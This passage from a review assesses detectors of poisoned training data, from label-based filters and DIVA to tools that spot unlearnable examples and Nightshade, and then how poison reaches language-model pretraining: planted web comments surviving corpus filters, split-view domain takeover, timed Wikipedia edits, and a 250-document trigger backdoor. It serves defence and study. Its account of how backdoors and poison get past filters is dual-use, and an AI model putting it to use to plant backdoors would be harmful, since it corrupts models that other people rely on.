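| None | Neighbours' vote | 2% | 30% | 48% | 32% |
| 20% | DIVA | 28% | 52% | 60% | 74% |
| 20% | Neighbours' vote | 12% | 60% | 70% | 28% |
| 40% | DIVA | 50% | 54% | 64% | 68% |
| 40% | Neighbours' vote | 54% | 78% | 80% | 24% |

At 40% noise, DIVA flags half of unpoisoned datasets and 54% of those with 10% poison, so its verdict is almost useless to the defender. Even at 10% noise, a level not shown in the table, it flags 12% of unpoisoned datasets. Noise at the 10% level is plausible, since Larson and Leach found a similar share of bad labels in their scanned documents.

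At 20% noise, the neighbours' vote raised fewer than half as many false alarms as DIVA and caught more of the datasets with 10% or 20% poison. DIVA was better only when the poison rate was high. Chang and colleagues conclude that noise does not generally compromise DIVA and that the vote cannot distinguish noise from poison, which is a sharper contrast than their figures support.

The defender could raise the threshold for noisy data, but would first have to know how noisy the data are. A high predicted loss of accuracy may still be a good reason to reject a dataset, but not to accuse its supplier of degrading it deliberately.

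### Screening a thousand datasets

Suppose a company screens 1,000 datasets, of which 10 contain 20% poison and the rest are clean. At the rates measured on noise-free artificial data, DIVA would catch about 5 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 20 of the 990 clean ones, so only about a fifth of its flags would be correct. The next table compares this with two other cases, all using DIVA's measured rates.

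| Situation | Poisoned datasets caught | Unpoisoned datasets flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 poisoned, no label noise | 5 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 21% |
| 10 of 1,000 poisoned, 10% label noise in all | 6 of 10 | 119 of 990 | 4.5% |
| 500 of 1,000 poisoned, no label noise | 260 of 500 | 10 of 500 | 96% |

The detector is equally good in the first and last cases. As with individual points, precision depends on how common the poison is.

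Passing the test isn't very reassuring either. In the first case, about 5 of the 975 datasets that pass are poisoned, so a pass reduces the chance that a dataset is poisoned from 1% to 0.5%. A flag raises it from 1% to 21%, which could justify looking more closely at the dataset but probably not refusing to buy it.

The false-positive rate matters most when poisoning is rare, but DIVA's true rate is uncertain. Chang and colleagues set the rate to 2% on the same 50 datasets that they then used for testing, so they chose that figure more than they measured it. Even on 50 new datasets, one false alarm would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean datasets with no false alarms.

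### Other detectors

DIVA has had little independent scrutiny. In May 2025, the computer-science index dblp still listed Chang and colleagues' paper only as a preprint, and no one else appears to have published a replication.

Complexity measures are also used in distributed learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data. In *Data complexity-based batch sanitization method against poison in distributed learning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2024) train a detector on these measures to check batches of data for poison before a device uses them. Rejecting a batch wastes less good data than rejecting a whole dataset. The detector learns from known examples of poison, and the researchers propose retraining it as new attacks appear.

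In *Mitigating Gradient-Based Data Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Sanapala and Gondi (2024) claim much better results for a detector called ML-Filter, with detection rates of 99.63% for known attacks and 98% for unknown ones. ML-Filter divides a dataset into clusters and measures the distances between them. It rejects the dataset if a distance falls within the range previously found between clean images and altered copies of them.

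There is good reason to doubt that these results carry over to availability poisoning, because the altered images came from methods developed to fool a trained model, not to damage one through its training data. The rule also has a weakness, which is that clean clusters, such as images of two different digits, could lie within the same range of distances. A detection rate alone doesn't measure how often that happens.

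A defender who has a clean dataset for the same task can compare it with the suspect one. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, Gallagher et al., 2025) introduces the Conformal Separability Test for this comparison. The defender trains one model on each dataset and gives both models the same test input. For each possible label, each model produces a p-value, which is low if the label fits the input unusually badly compared with other examples. The test flags the input if no label has a p-value above a threshold, such as 0.05, under both models.

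For example, the model trained on clean data might give a picture of a stop sign a p-value of 0.80 for "stop" and 0.02 for "speed limit", while the model trained on suspect data gives 0.01 and 0.70. The lower of the two models' values is 0.01 for "stop" and 0.02 for "speed limit", so the test flags the picture.

Esfandiari and colleagues prove that such a flag has a probability of at most 9.75% at this threshold if the two datasets are independent samples and the order of examples within each carries no information. They also prove that every effective attack is detectable, but only under a narrow definition of "effective". The attacker's label must be implausible under the clean model and the only plausible label under the poisoned one, so the two models have no plausible label in common by definition. Availability poison that only made a model less certain might not meet this definition.

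In a backdoor test on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, the method missed 1.4% of 500 images carrying the trigger and flagged 1.6% of 500 clean ones. These rates are for test images, not datasets, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger would have no images carrying it to test. The method might be better suited to availability poisoning, which causes errors on ordinary inputs. Esfandiari and colleagues did not try this, but a defender could run the method on many unlabelled inputs to see whether it flags more than expected.

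The method is most useful for a data source that was once clean but may have been tampered with since. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* does not establish how much clean data the comparison needs. If the defender already has enough clean data to train a good model, the suspect dataset may not be worth the risk.

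## Finding poison whose labels are correct

Most of the filters described so far look for labels that conflict with the rest of the data, so they miss clean-label poison, where the attacker changes only the features. Checking by eye helps little, since Zeng and colleagues' annotators missed over 86% of clean-label poisoned images. If the attacker has altered every example, there is also no clean majority to compare against.

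### A pattern in place of the picture

Unlearnable examples are images with small changes that a model learns in place of the real content. If someone adds one faint pattern to every cat photograph and another to every dog photograph, a network can sort the photographs by pattern without learning what a cat looks like. It then does very well on the treated photographs but fails on ordinary ones, which lack the patterns.

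*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) measured this effect on CIFAR-10, changing each colour value by at most 8/255 (about 3% of the range). Networks trained on five kinds of treated data classified at least 99.98% of held-out treated images correctly, but only 10% to 15% of ordinary images, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A defender who sets aside part of the supplied data for validation would see only the near-perfect score.

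Even 20 correctly labelled photographs from another source would expose the problem, because the network would get only two or three of them right. But the defender would have to train the full network first, and be sure that nobody had tampered with the 20 photographs.

If only some of the images are poisoned, the label-likelihood filter would probably discard the clean ones first, because the network fits the poisoned ones more easily.

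The people who alter images this way are often protecting their own data. Researchers first proposed unlearnable examples as a privacy tool for people who post photographs online and don't want strangers to train models on them. A company could also use unlearnable examples to publish a dataset that unlicensed users can't train on. Artists use related tools, such as Glaze and Nightshade, to deter companies from training image generators on their work. When a defender detects such changes, the owner may therefore have made them to prevent training without permission rather than to attack a model.

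### Data that are too easy to fit

A pattern that a network can learn quickly is also easy for a much simpler model to learn. A linear model, which only adds up weighted pixel values, fits at most 47% of the labels in clean CIFAR-10. If it fits nearly all the labels in a similar dataset, they can probably be predicted from something other than what the pictures show. The warning sign here is a dataset that looks too easy, whereas DIVA flags datasets that look too hard for the accuracy observed on them.

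The simplest case shows why this works. Each class $k$ has a pattern $v_k$ that raises or lowers each of an image's $d$ values by $\epsilon$, with the signs chosen at random. A linear model can use the patterns themselves as weights. For a treated image $x + v_y$ of class $y$, its score for class $k$ is

$$v_k^\top (x + v_y) = v_k^\top x + v_k^\top v_y$$

When $k$ is the correct class, the last term is $d\epsilon^2$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with $\epsilon = 8/255$ this term is about 3.0. For any other class, the random signs mostly cancel, and the term is typically about 0.05 above or below zero. The image's own contribution, $v_k^\top x$, also partly cancels. In Zhu and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, this model classified 49,963 of the 50,000 treated images correctly.

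They also prove that some linear model classifies all $N$ treated images in $C$ classes correctly with a probability of at least

$$1 - NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18} + e^{-d/32}\right)$$

For CIFAR-10, this expression is far below zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee. With the same number of images and the same $\epsilon$, it rises above zero only when each image has at least about 253,000 values, roughly the size of a 290 × 290 colour image. The evidence for using the test on small images therefore comes from experiments.

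### The simple-network test

The detector gives a verdict on a whole dataset:

1. Take a linear model, or a neural network with two layers whose hidden layer has as many units as the image has values.
2. Train it on the entire suspect dataset.
3. Measure its accuracy on the same data.
4. Flag the dataset if the accuracy is above 70%.

The model has to be simple. Zhu and colleagues found that a three-layer network fits clean data too well for the test to work.

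The next table gives the training accuracy, in per cent, for six kinds of treatment. Region-16 divides the image into 16 blocks and changes each block uniformly. Err-min changes the image to make its label easy to fit, and Err-max changes it to increase a model's error. RobustEM is designed to remain effective against a training method that resists small changes.

| Treatment | Linear, CIFAR-10 | Linear, CIFAR-100 | Linear, Tiny ImageNet | Two-layer, CIFAR-10 | Two-layer, CIFAR-100 | Two-layer, Tiny ImageNet |
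|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 31.7 | 49.4 | 57.3 | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| Random pattern per class | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 84.2 | 97.8 |
| Region-16 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 97.8 |
| Err-min, per image | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 83.9 | 97.2 |
| Err-min, per class | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 84.8 | 98.3 |
| Err-max | 82.5 | 37.4 | 63.9 | 97.5 | 83.3 | 97.3 |
| RobustEM | 78.5 | 40.3 | 73.4 | 99.4 | 89.9 | 98.8 |

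The linear model missed three of the 18 treated datasets, while the two-layer network detected all 18. On a larger collection that included more treatments, the linear model missed six datasets and the two-layer network missed one.

Neither model produced a false positive, but judging by the counts, the experiments included only three clean datasets, too few to estimate the false-positive rate reliably. The test would probably flag clean MNIST digits, because Khan and Abusager's logistic regression scored about 90% on them. The defender therefore again needs a baseline from comparable clean data.

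The training procedure also affects how much of the data a model fits. A two-layer network of this width could reproduce any linear model, but it fitted only 7.2% of clean Tiny ImageNet, while the linear model fitted 49.4%. Its training must therefore have stopped far short of the best fit it could represent. Developers often alter training images at random to make a model more robust, and strong alterations can hide the signal. With strong alterations, the two-layer network fitted 27% of clean CIFAR-10, 35% of the Region-16 version and 27% of the RobustEM version, so all three datasets passed.

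### Shifting the brightness

Zhu and colleagues' other detector uses a full-sized network and a large brightness shift. The defender splits the suspect data into training and validation sets, then subtracts 0.5 from every value in the training images (values normally run from 0 to 1). This shift is about 16 times as large as the changes the poison adds. It disrupts what the network would learn from the pictures themselves, but the network can still use the added changes. The defender trains the network on the shifted images, tests it on the unshifted validation images, and flags the dataset if accuracy is above 70%.

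This accuracy was at least 94% for the six treatments in the table and at most 49% for the clean datasets. Adding 0.5 instead of subtracting it worked slightly less well and failed to detect RobustEM on Tiny ImageNet, where the accuracy was 68.6%.

The brightness test can also detect a partly treated dataset. With 60% of CIFAR-10 treated, it flagged all five treatments tested, at accuracies of 73% to 79%. It flagged two of the five with 40% treated, and one with 20%. These misses may do little harm to a model's overall accuracy, because Zhu and colleagues say that unlearnable examples work only when all the training data is treated. But to respect the wishes of a few owners in a large collection, a company would need a method that judges individual images.

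### Images treated with Nightshade

Detecting images altered by artists' tools requires a detector of that kind. Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, and an artist controls only a tiny share of the collection. Glaze makes it harder for a generator to imitate an artist's style. Nightshade tries to make the generator produce the wrong content for particular prompts, which is closer to targeted poisoning than to availability poisoning. Pictures altered by either tool still appear to match their captions. The University of Cambridge reported that people had downloaded the two tools nearly nine million times.

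Anyone can obtain these tools, so Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used them to make treated images and trained a model to recognise the changes. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) applied LightShed to both tools. It explains that LightShed suppresses the content of the picture, estimates what the tool added, and computes a detection score from that estimate. The study found that the changes are hard to see but consistently detectable because they have a regular structure.

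LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged none of the untreated ones. Foerster and colleagues also report that a single model can recognise the changes made by several tools. Even a false-positive rate too small to show up in a test could produce many false alarms among a billion web images. A trainer could easily do without those images, but a list of flagged artists might include many who had never used Nightshade.

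The defender needs treated examples to train such a detector, so the detector might miss data treated with a new or private tool. LightShed's project page offers the code only on request and for research.

*Nightshade* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool of that name, discussed detection before LightShed appeared. It argues that a detector would have to process millions or billions of images. Even an efficient detector, it adds, would serve the artist's purpose, because trainers would leave the flagged images out, making Nightshade in effect a "do-not-train" filter.

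That argument holds only if trainers discard the images they flag, but LightShed can also restore those images for training. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that protections based on small changes to an image remain vulnerable. UTSA (2025), the Texas university where one of LightShed's creators works, says the team meant the research as a call for better tools, not an attack on existing ones.

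*Glaze* (2023) also concedes that any such system is inherently hard to keep effective against future methods. When an earlier paper claimed to undo Glaze's changes, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested its code and reported several limitations in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, but that reply doesn't address LightShed. Two of the tools' makers, Ben Zhao and Haitao Zheng, told Scientific American that protecting artists in the long term will require clearer copyright law. An artist in the same article planned to keep using both tools as the best option available.

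### A watermark for authorised users

An owner who treats data to protect it may still want some people to know. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) gives the example of a company that publishes treated dashcam images. Anyone can download them, but only approved research laboratories receive a secret key for detecting the treatment. The company can also give those laboratories software that reverses the treatment.

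The key $\zeta$ is a list of $d$ numbers, one for each value in an image. To check an image $x$, the laboratory computes the score $\zeta^\top x$ and compares it with a threshold. The watermark changes $q$ of the image's values by at most $\epsilon_w$ each to raise this score. If the key's entries are all +1 or −1, changing 1,000 values by 8/255 in the matching directions raises the score by about 31.

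In the "post-poisoning" version of the watermark, a third party adds it to images that are already treated. In the "poisoning-concurrent" version, the owner reserves $q$ values for the watermark and puts the protective changes in the rest. The watermark is easier to detect in the concurrent version because the key can be limited to the reserved values, and the others would only add random variation to the score.

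Each version's guarantee holds for a single key used on all the images. The defender or owner picks a tolerance $\omega$, and the watermark must be long enough to satisfy the condition in the table.

| Version | Required length $q$ | Treated images score above | Untreated images score below | Share of images covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-poisoning | more than $\frac{2}{\epsilon_w}\sqrt{2d\log\frac{1}{\omega}}$ | $q\epsilon_w/2$ | $q\epsilon_w/4$ | at least $1-2\omega$ |
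| Concurrent | more than $\frac{9}{2\epsilon_w^2}\log\frac{1}{\omega}$ | $2q\epsilon_w/3$ | $q\epsilon_w/3$ | at least $1-\omega$ |

With enough images, the guarantee holds with high probability. It extends to new images from the same source only if the number of images is at least of the same order as $d$. In the concurrent version, $q$ also has an upper limit proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ divided by the size of the protective changes, because a longer watermark leaves too little room for those changes.

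With $\omega = 0.05$ and $\epsilon_w = 8/255$, CIFAR-10 images are too small to meet these conditions. The post-poisoning version needs about 8,650 values per image and the concurrent version about 13,700, but each image has only 3,072. Colour images 224 pixels square have 150,528 values, which exceeds the respective requirements of about 60,500 and 13,700.

Zhu and colleagues still tested the watermark on CIFAR-10, but the theorem doesn't guarantee their results. The next table covers one kind of unlearnable example. The AUC here measures how well the detector separates treated images from untreated ones. The test accuracy is for a network trained on the treated data, so low accuracy means the protection still works.

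| Values watermarked | Post-poisoning AUC | Concurrent AUC | Post-poisoning test accuracy | Concurrent test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.781 | 0.993 | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.950 | 0.999 | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| 2,000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| 2,500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 10.4% | 88.8% |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 10.0% | 91.8% |

With 1,000 to 2,000 values, the concurrent watermark is almost perfectly detectable and the protection still works, but with 2,500 the protection fails. For another kind of unlearnable example, the protection weakened with fewer values, and test accuracy had already risen to 22% at 1,000 and 39% at 2,000.

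Someone who obtained the key could add a false watermark to other images. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the owner also publish a code for each image, computed with a separate secret key. But a supplier who wants to damage someone else's model has no reason to add a watermark, so the absence of one doesn't show that the data is safe.

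## Screening text collected for language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that its developers have mostly copied from the web. Most of the filters described so far can't be used in this first and longest stage of training, called pretraining. Web pages carry no class labels, so a filter can't compare a page's label with those of its neighbours. Nelson and colleagues repeated training to test one email, but training a large model costs too much to repeat for one document. There is also no clean copy of the web to compare the pages with.

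Developers run web text through a series of filters built to remove low-quality pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that these filters assess whole documents and have no specific means of detecting an attack.

### Copies, nonsense and poor writing

Deduplication removes repeated copies of a document. If someone posts the same page of nonsense at 10,000 addresses, deduplication keeps only one copy, but if the pages all differ, it keeps all 10,000.

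Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A reference model, already trained on other data, gives each token a probability $p_i$ based on the tokens before it. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the text was as hard to predict as a series of choices among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity is closely related to label likelihood, but it is based on the probability of the next token instead of the label.

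In the table, the reference model scores the four words after "Water", counting each word as one token. The probabilities are invented.

| Text | Probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Water boils at 100 degrees | 1/50, 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 | 5.3 |
| Water boils at 60 degrees | 1/50, 1/4, 1/100, 1/2 | 14 |
| Water pump gasket 8mm steel | 1/100, 1/500, 1/2,000, 1/100 | 316 |
| Water plum at fiscal degrees | 1/50,000, 1/200, 1/50,000, 1/1,000 | 4,729 |

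For the first text, the inverse probabilities multiply to 800, and the fourth root of 800 is 5.3. A filter that discards every text scoring above 100 catches the nonsense in the last row, but it also discards a genuine line from a parts catalogue and keeps the false statement about boiling water. Text that repeats one phrase would also pass, because repetition is easy to predict.

Measuring the perplexity of a whole page can miss a short stretch of nonsense. Suppose a page has 1,000 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 15, and someone adds a comment of 50 tokens with a perplexity of 4,729. The perplexity of the whole page rises only to about 20. Scoring short passages separately would expose the comment, but it would also flag more tables, code and lists of names.

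A quality classifier is a small model that scores how closely a page resembles text the developers consider good, such as Wikipedia articles or educational material. It would probably reject the dictionary emails from the SpamBayes attack, since long lists of unrelated words don't resemble such text. A well-written page of false statements could score highly, because the score depends on style and subject matter rather than accuracy.

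### How much planted text gets through

Graf and colleagues measured how much planted text would survive the filters used to build Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus. They copied pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and replaced the readers' comments in their copies with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The next table gives the share of pages that passed each filtering stage, out of those that had passed the earlier stages.

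| Stage | Pages that pass |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% |

Deduplication made no difference, presumably because the rest of each page was unique. Of 1,000 pages whose planted comments survived the conversion, about 288 would pass the rules, 116 the language filter and 55 the quality classifier. Multiplying all five rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt to plant text on a random page gets that text into the corpus.

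The filters removed about 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but they also removed most pages with their original comments, a false-positive rate of about 93%. The planted text therefore made little difference to which pages the filters rejected.

The 0.13% figure could be too high because it counts every page with comments as open to the attacker. In a separate tally, only 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. The figure also applies to a single set of filters, and other developers' filters may differ. Graf and colleagues looked at over a million advertising slots and found no text adverts in the stored pages, so planting text through adverts would not work.

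Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on poisoned pages that had passed the filters, and found that it works well against gibberish but poorly against fluent falsehoods. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65.3%.

They suggest treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find new comments. They did not test these measures, so the detection rates are unknown. Removing all comments would keep out harmful text posted this way wherever the software recognised the comments, but it would also discard all genuine discussion in them.

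### Trusted addresses and changed contents

Developers use source lists to include or exclude particular websites. A list of blocked sites removes pages from known spammers, but it misses comments planted on reputable sites and can also miss reputable domains that have changed owners.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can change what users download after a dataset has been published. Many collections of captioned images contain only captions and web addresses, so each user has to download the images. If a domain's owner lets it lapse, someone else can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the collection later. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different data. They estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least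 0.01% of the images in the large collections LAION-400M or COYO-700M.

Researchers bought a few lapsed domains to count visits, without serving any images from them, and recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of real attacks in two collections and found none.

A content hash prevents this substitution. A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file into a short code, and no one knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. The maintainer publishes each image's code with the image's address. After downloading the image, the user's software computes the code again and discards the image if the codes differ.

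The check also discards images with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, and website owners often resize, crop or re-encode images. A user who enforced the hashes would lose 62% of the images still available. Hashes that tolerate small changes would save many of them, but an attacker could craft malicious images that still match.

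Six of the collections adopted SHA-256 hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. Three collections that appeared after the paper's first release did not have them.

A hash shows only that the data haven't changed since the maintainer computed it, so it can't detect poison that was already there. Many developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which can contain such poison. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps any bad edit that is live when the article is copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could predict the copying times well enough to poison 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits to test this, and they expected edit limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that figure. The median estimate for other languages was 8.2%.

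Holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime would remove many bad edits. Within five minutes, editors on English Wikipedia had reverted about 50% of the bad edits they eventually caught, and within a day they had reverted 90%. The delay would therefore cut the share of these edits left in the snapshot from about half to a tenth.

Common Crawl has no trusted original to hash and no editors to correct it. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting information only if it appears on many different sites, which would force an attacker to control more of them. They leave the details to future work.

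### Two hundred and fifty documents

Estimates of how much poisoned text an attacker can plant are usually percentages, because they assume that a larger training set needs more poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

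Researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document began with genuine text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The aim was to make the models write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. After the trigger phrase, the perplexity of the models' output rose by more than 200, well above the rise of 50 that Souly and colleagues judged enough for noticeably degraded text.

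The researchers call this a denial-of-service attack, but it is a backdoor, not availability poisoning, because someone who never typed the trigger phrase would see no fault. The study's benchmark tests support this, although they used a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. That model's scores on eight standard benchmarks were all within one percentage point of the unpoisoned model's. The experiments therefore don't show that 250 documents can make a model worse at ordinary tasks.

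The number 250 also refers only to documents that reach the training run. These documents consisted largely of random tokens, so a perplexity filter would probably catch many of them, and rewriting would destroy most of the gibberish. Souly and colleagues caution that screening for high-perplexity tokens may produce false positives, because real data contains many anomalies. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and that their pretraining backdoors did not survive the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. Other researchers have found backdoors in larger models that did survive this stage.

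Graf and colleagues combine the figure of 250 poisoned documents with their own inclusion rate of 0.13%, which implies that an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. The attacker would probably need more, because the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, many times the length of a planted comment, and nobody has shown that 250 comments would have the same effect.

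### One document in a million

The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. If a document averages 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones are about one in a million. Methods that estimate a poison rate can't reliably detect one that low. When Müller and colleagues ran their label-likelihood filter on clean data, its estimates had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, more than 10,000 times the rate it would need to detect here. The smallest trim in the iTrim tests, 2.7% of the points, would remove 7 million documents. Comparing accuracies, as DIVA does, wouldn't reveal the poison either, because ordinary accuracy doesn't fall.

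With poison this rare, even a good point-level detector would have very low precision. If it caught 95% of the poison and wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents, fewer than one flag in 10,000 would be correct.

The same detector would still be quite useful as a filter. A developer can usually spare 1% of a web corpus, and only about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents would remain, far fewer than the 100 with which the attack failed in the experiments. If the attacker had planted 5,000 documents, however, 250 would remain. For this kind of attack, a defender should therefore judge a filter by the number of poisoned documents it leaves behind, not by the poison rate.

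Souly and colleagues call for defences that work at scale against a constant number of poisoned documents. They did not measure whether general damage to a model also depends on the number of poisoned documents. It seems more likely to depend on the share of bad text, because a model's responses to ordinary inputs draw on everything it has learned, while no clean examples contain a rare trigger phrase and counteract the poisoned ones.

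### False medical claims

Medical misinformation in training data can do harm without a trigger phrase. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues added false medical text that made up 0.001% of the training data for language models. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the research, says the misinformation was AI-generated and the training set was the Pile, a popular public collection.

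The damage was limited to one subject, so the attack falls between targeted and availability poisoning. The usual filters are poorly suited to detecting it because fluent false claims can have low perplexity and look like good writing.

The study screens the model's answers, not its training data, by checking them against a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts and the relations between them. This method caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, with an F1 score of 85.7%, so roughly a fifth of the responses it flagged were harmless. These figures don't measure how well anyone could find the false documents before training. A developer could try the same kind of check on training text, but would need a trustworthy database for every subject the text covers.

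Graf and colleagues also found an effect when 0.001% of tokens came from planted text favouring one company over its rival. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred that company in 63.7% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a model trained on clean text. After further training to follow instructions, the difference shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. The experiment concerned opinions about brands, so the result may not carry over to medical facts.

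*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 review of risks in health systems, calls expert screening of all the collected text impractical and prohibitively expensive.

### Smaller datasets and deliberate campaigns

Finding poisoned data is more practical in fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) studies models that summarise documents. One of its defences looks for poisoned pairs of documents and summaries by identifying the training examples that most influence the model, an idea related to the influence functions described earlier.

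The paper calls searching large datasets for poisoned examples costly and impractical, and its second defence needs no training data. The defender makes small, meaning-preserving changes to a document's opening sentences, then measures how much the model's summary deteriorates. A large deterioration suggests a poisoned model, because such models rely too heavily on the position of a sentence. The test requires a trained model, so it cannot keep bad data out of training, but it suits someone who has downloaded a model.

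The 2026 work on pretraining data appears to contain no measured detection rate for text designed to make a language model generally worse. The nearest substitutes are the rates from Graf and colleagues, which are for filters that also discard most clean pages.

At least one group is trying to supply such text. In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project whose stated aim is to sabotage AI models by feeding bad training data to the crawlers that collect web pages for AI companies. According to Futurism, a source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. It is unknown whether Poison Fountain has affected any model.

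The project's main obstacle may be the amount of text needed for general damage. The dictionary emails crippled SpamBayes when they made up 1% of its training messages. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 1% is 2.6 billion tokens, about 6,000 times as much text as in the 250 backdoor documents. All of it would have to pass the filters, and it is not known whether 1% would be enough.

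## What access each method assumes and who has it

A detection method is only useful to someone who has the access it requires. A model's developer usually has the training set, but an auditor may have only the finished model, and a contributor may have only their own records.

### Requirements of the main methods

In the table, "training on it" means fitting a classification or regression model to the suspect data. The amounts of trusted data come from each method's main tests.

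| Method | Training set with labels | Training on it | Poison rate | Trusted points | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centroid, slab | yes | no | helps set the threshold | no | no |
| Neighbours' vote | yes | no | helps set $k$ | 100, to choose $k$ | no |
| Outlier detectors of Paudice and colleagues | yes | no | no | as many as the clean training points | no |
| Label likelihood, Müller and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | no |
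| Trim | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| iTrim | yes | yes | an upper limit | no | no |
| Cluster removal, Tavallali and colleagues | yes | yes | no | 8% of the training set | no |
| RONI | one example at a time | in small trials | no | yes | no |
| De-Pois | yes | no | no | 20% of the training set | no |
| SAGE | examples without labels | no | no | 22, two of them poison | one, to learn features |
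| Simple-network test | yes | yes | no | no | clean data for a baseline |
| DIVA | yes | yes | no | no | many, with clean test sets |

Müller and colleagues call the dataset and a model "the most unrestricted input conceivable" and conclude that their defence applies in any real-world setting. That holds for anyone who is about to train the model anyway. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) points out that some free and open licences prohibit training, so other people may be able to download a dataset but not be free to train on it. If a licence prohibits training even a test model, they can still use the distance filters and the neighbours' vote.

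The label-likelihood filter also needs clean data to outnumber poison. Müller and colleagues consider this reasonable for crowd-sourced data, where one malicious person can supply only a small part. The assumption is harder to justify when one company supplies the whole dataset.

Trusted points take work to obtain. Tavallali and colleagues suggest that verifying 5–10% of the training set would be enough in practice. In their main MNIST test, 8% came to about 1,120 images. Retraining for each of their 15 cut-offs takes little compute for prototypes but would take a lot for a large neural network.

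### Developers, hosts and contributors

A developer who collects the data and trains the model can run any method in the table if they can get the extra inputs it needs. They rarely know the poison rate, and they have to pay for trusted data points or check examples themselves. The size of the dataset also limits them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists searching for problematic data among trillions of tokens as an unsolved problem, and cites one collection of English web text that takes up 45 terabytes.

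Many developers adapt a model that another company trained. They can screen the data they add, but they have no more access to the original training data than an outsider does.

A dataset host, such as an online repository, can see the examples, their labels, the uploader's account and earlier versions of the files. It can run the distance filters and the neighbours' vote, and it can train test models if it has the computers and permission. A host is well placed to run DIVA because it already stores many other datasets, though it would need to know that some of them are clean. It usually doesn't know which model a user will train, so it can't measure the harm to that model.

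Some hosts hold even less, such as the host of LAION-5B, which stores only web addresses and descriptions. Reuel and colleagues note that when harmful images are removed from such a list, anyone who compares the old and new lists can see which addresses have gone. If a host removed poison this way, the attacker would learn which examples the host had caught. Keeping the change log private would prevent that, but would also make the host's decisions harder for honest users to check.

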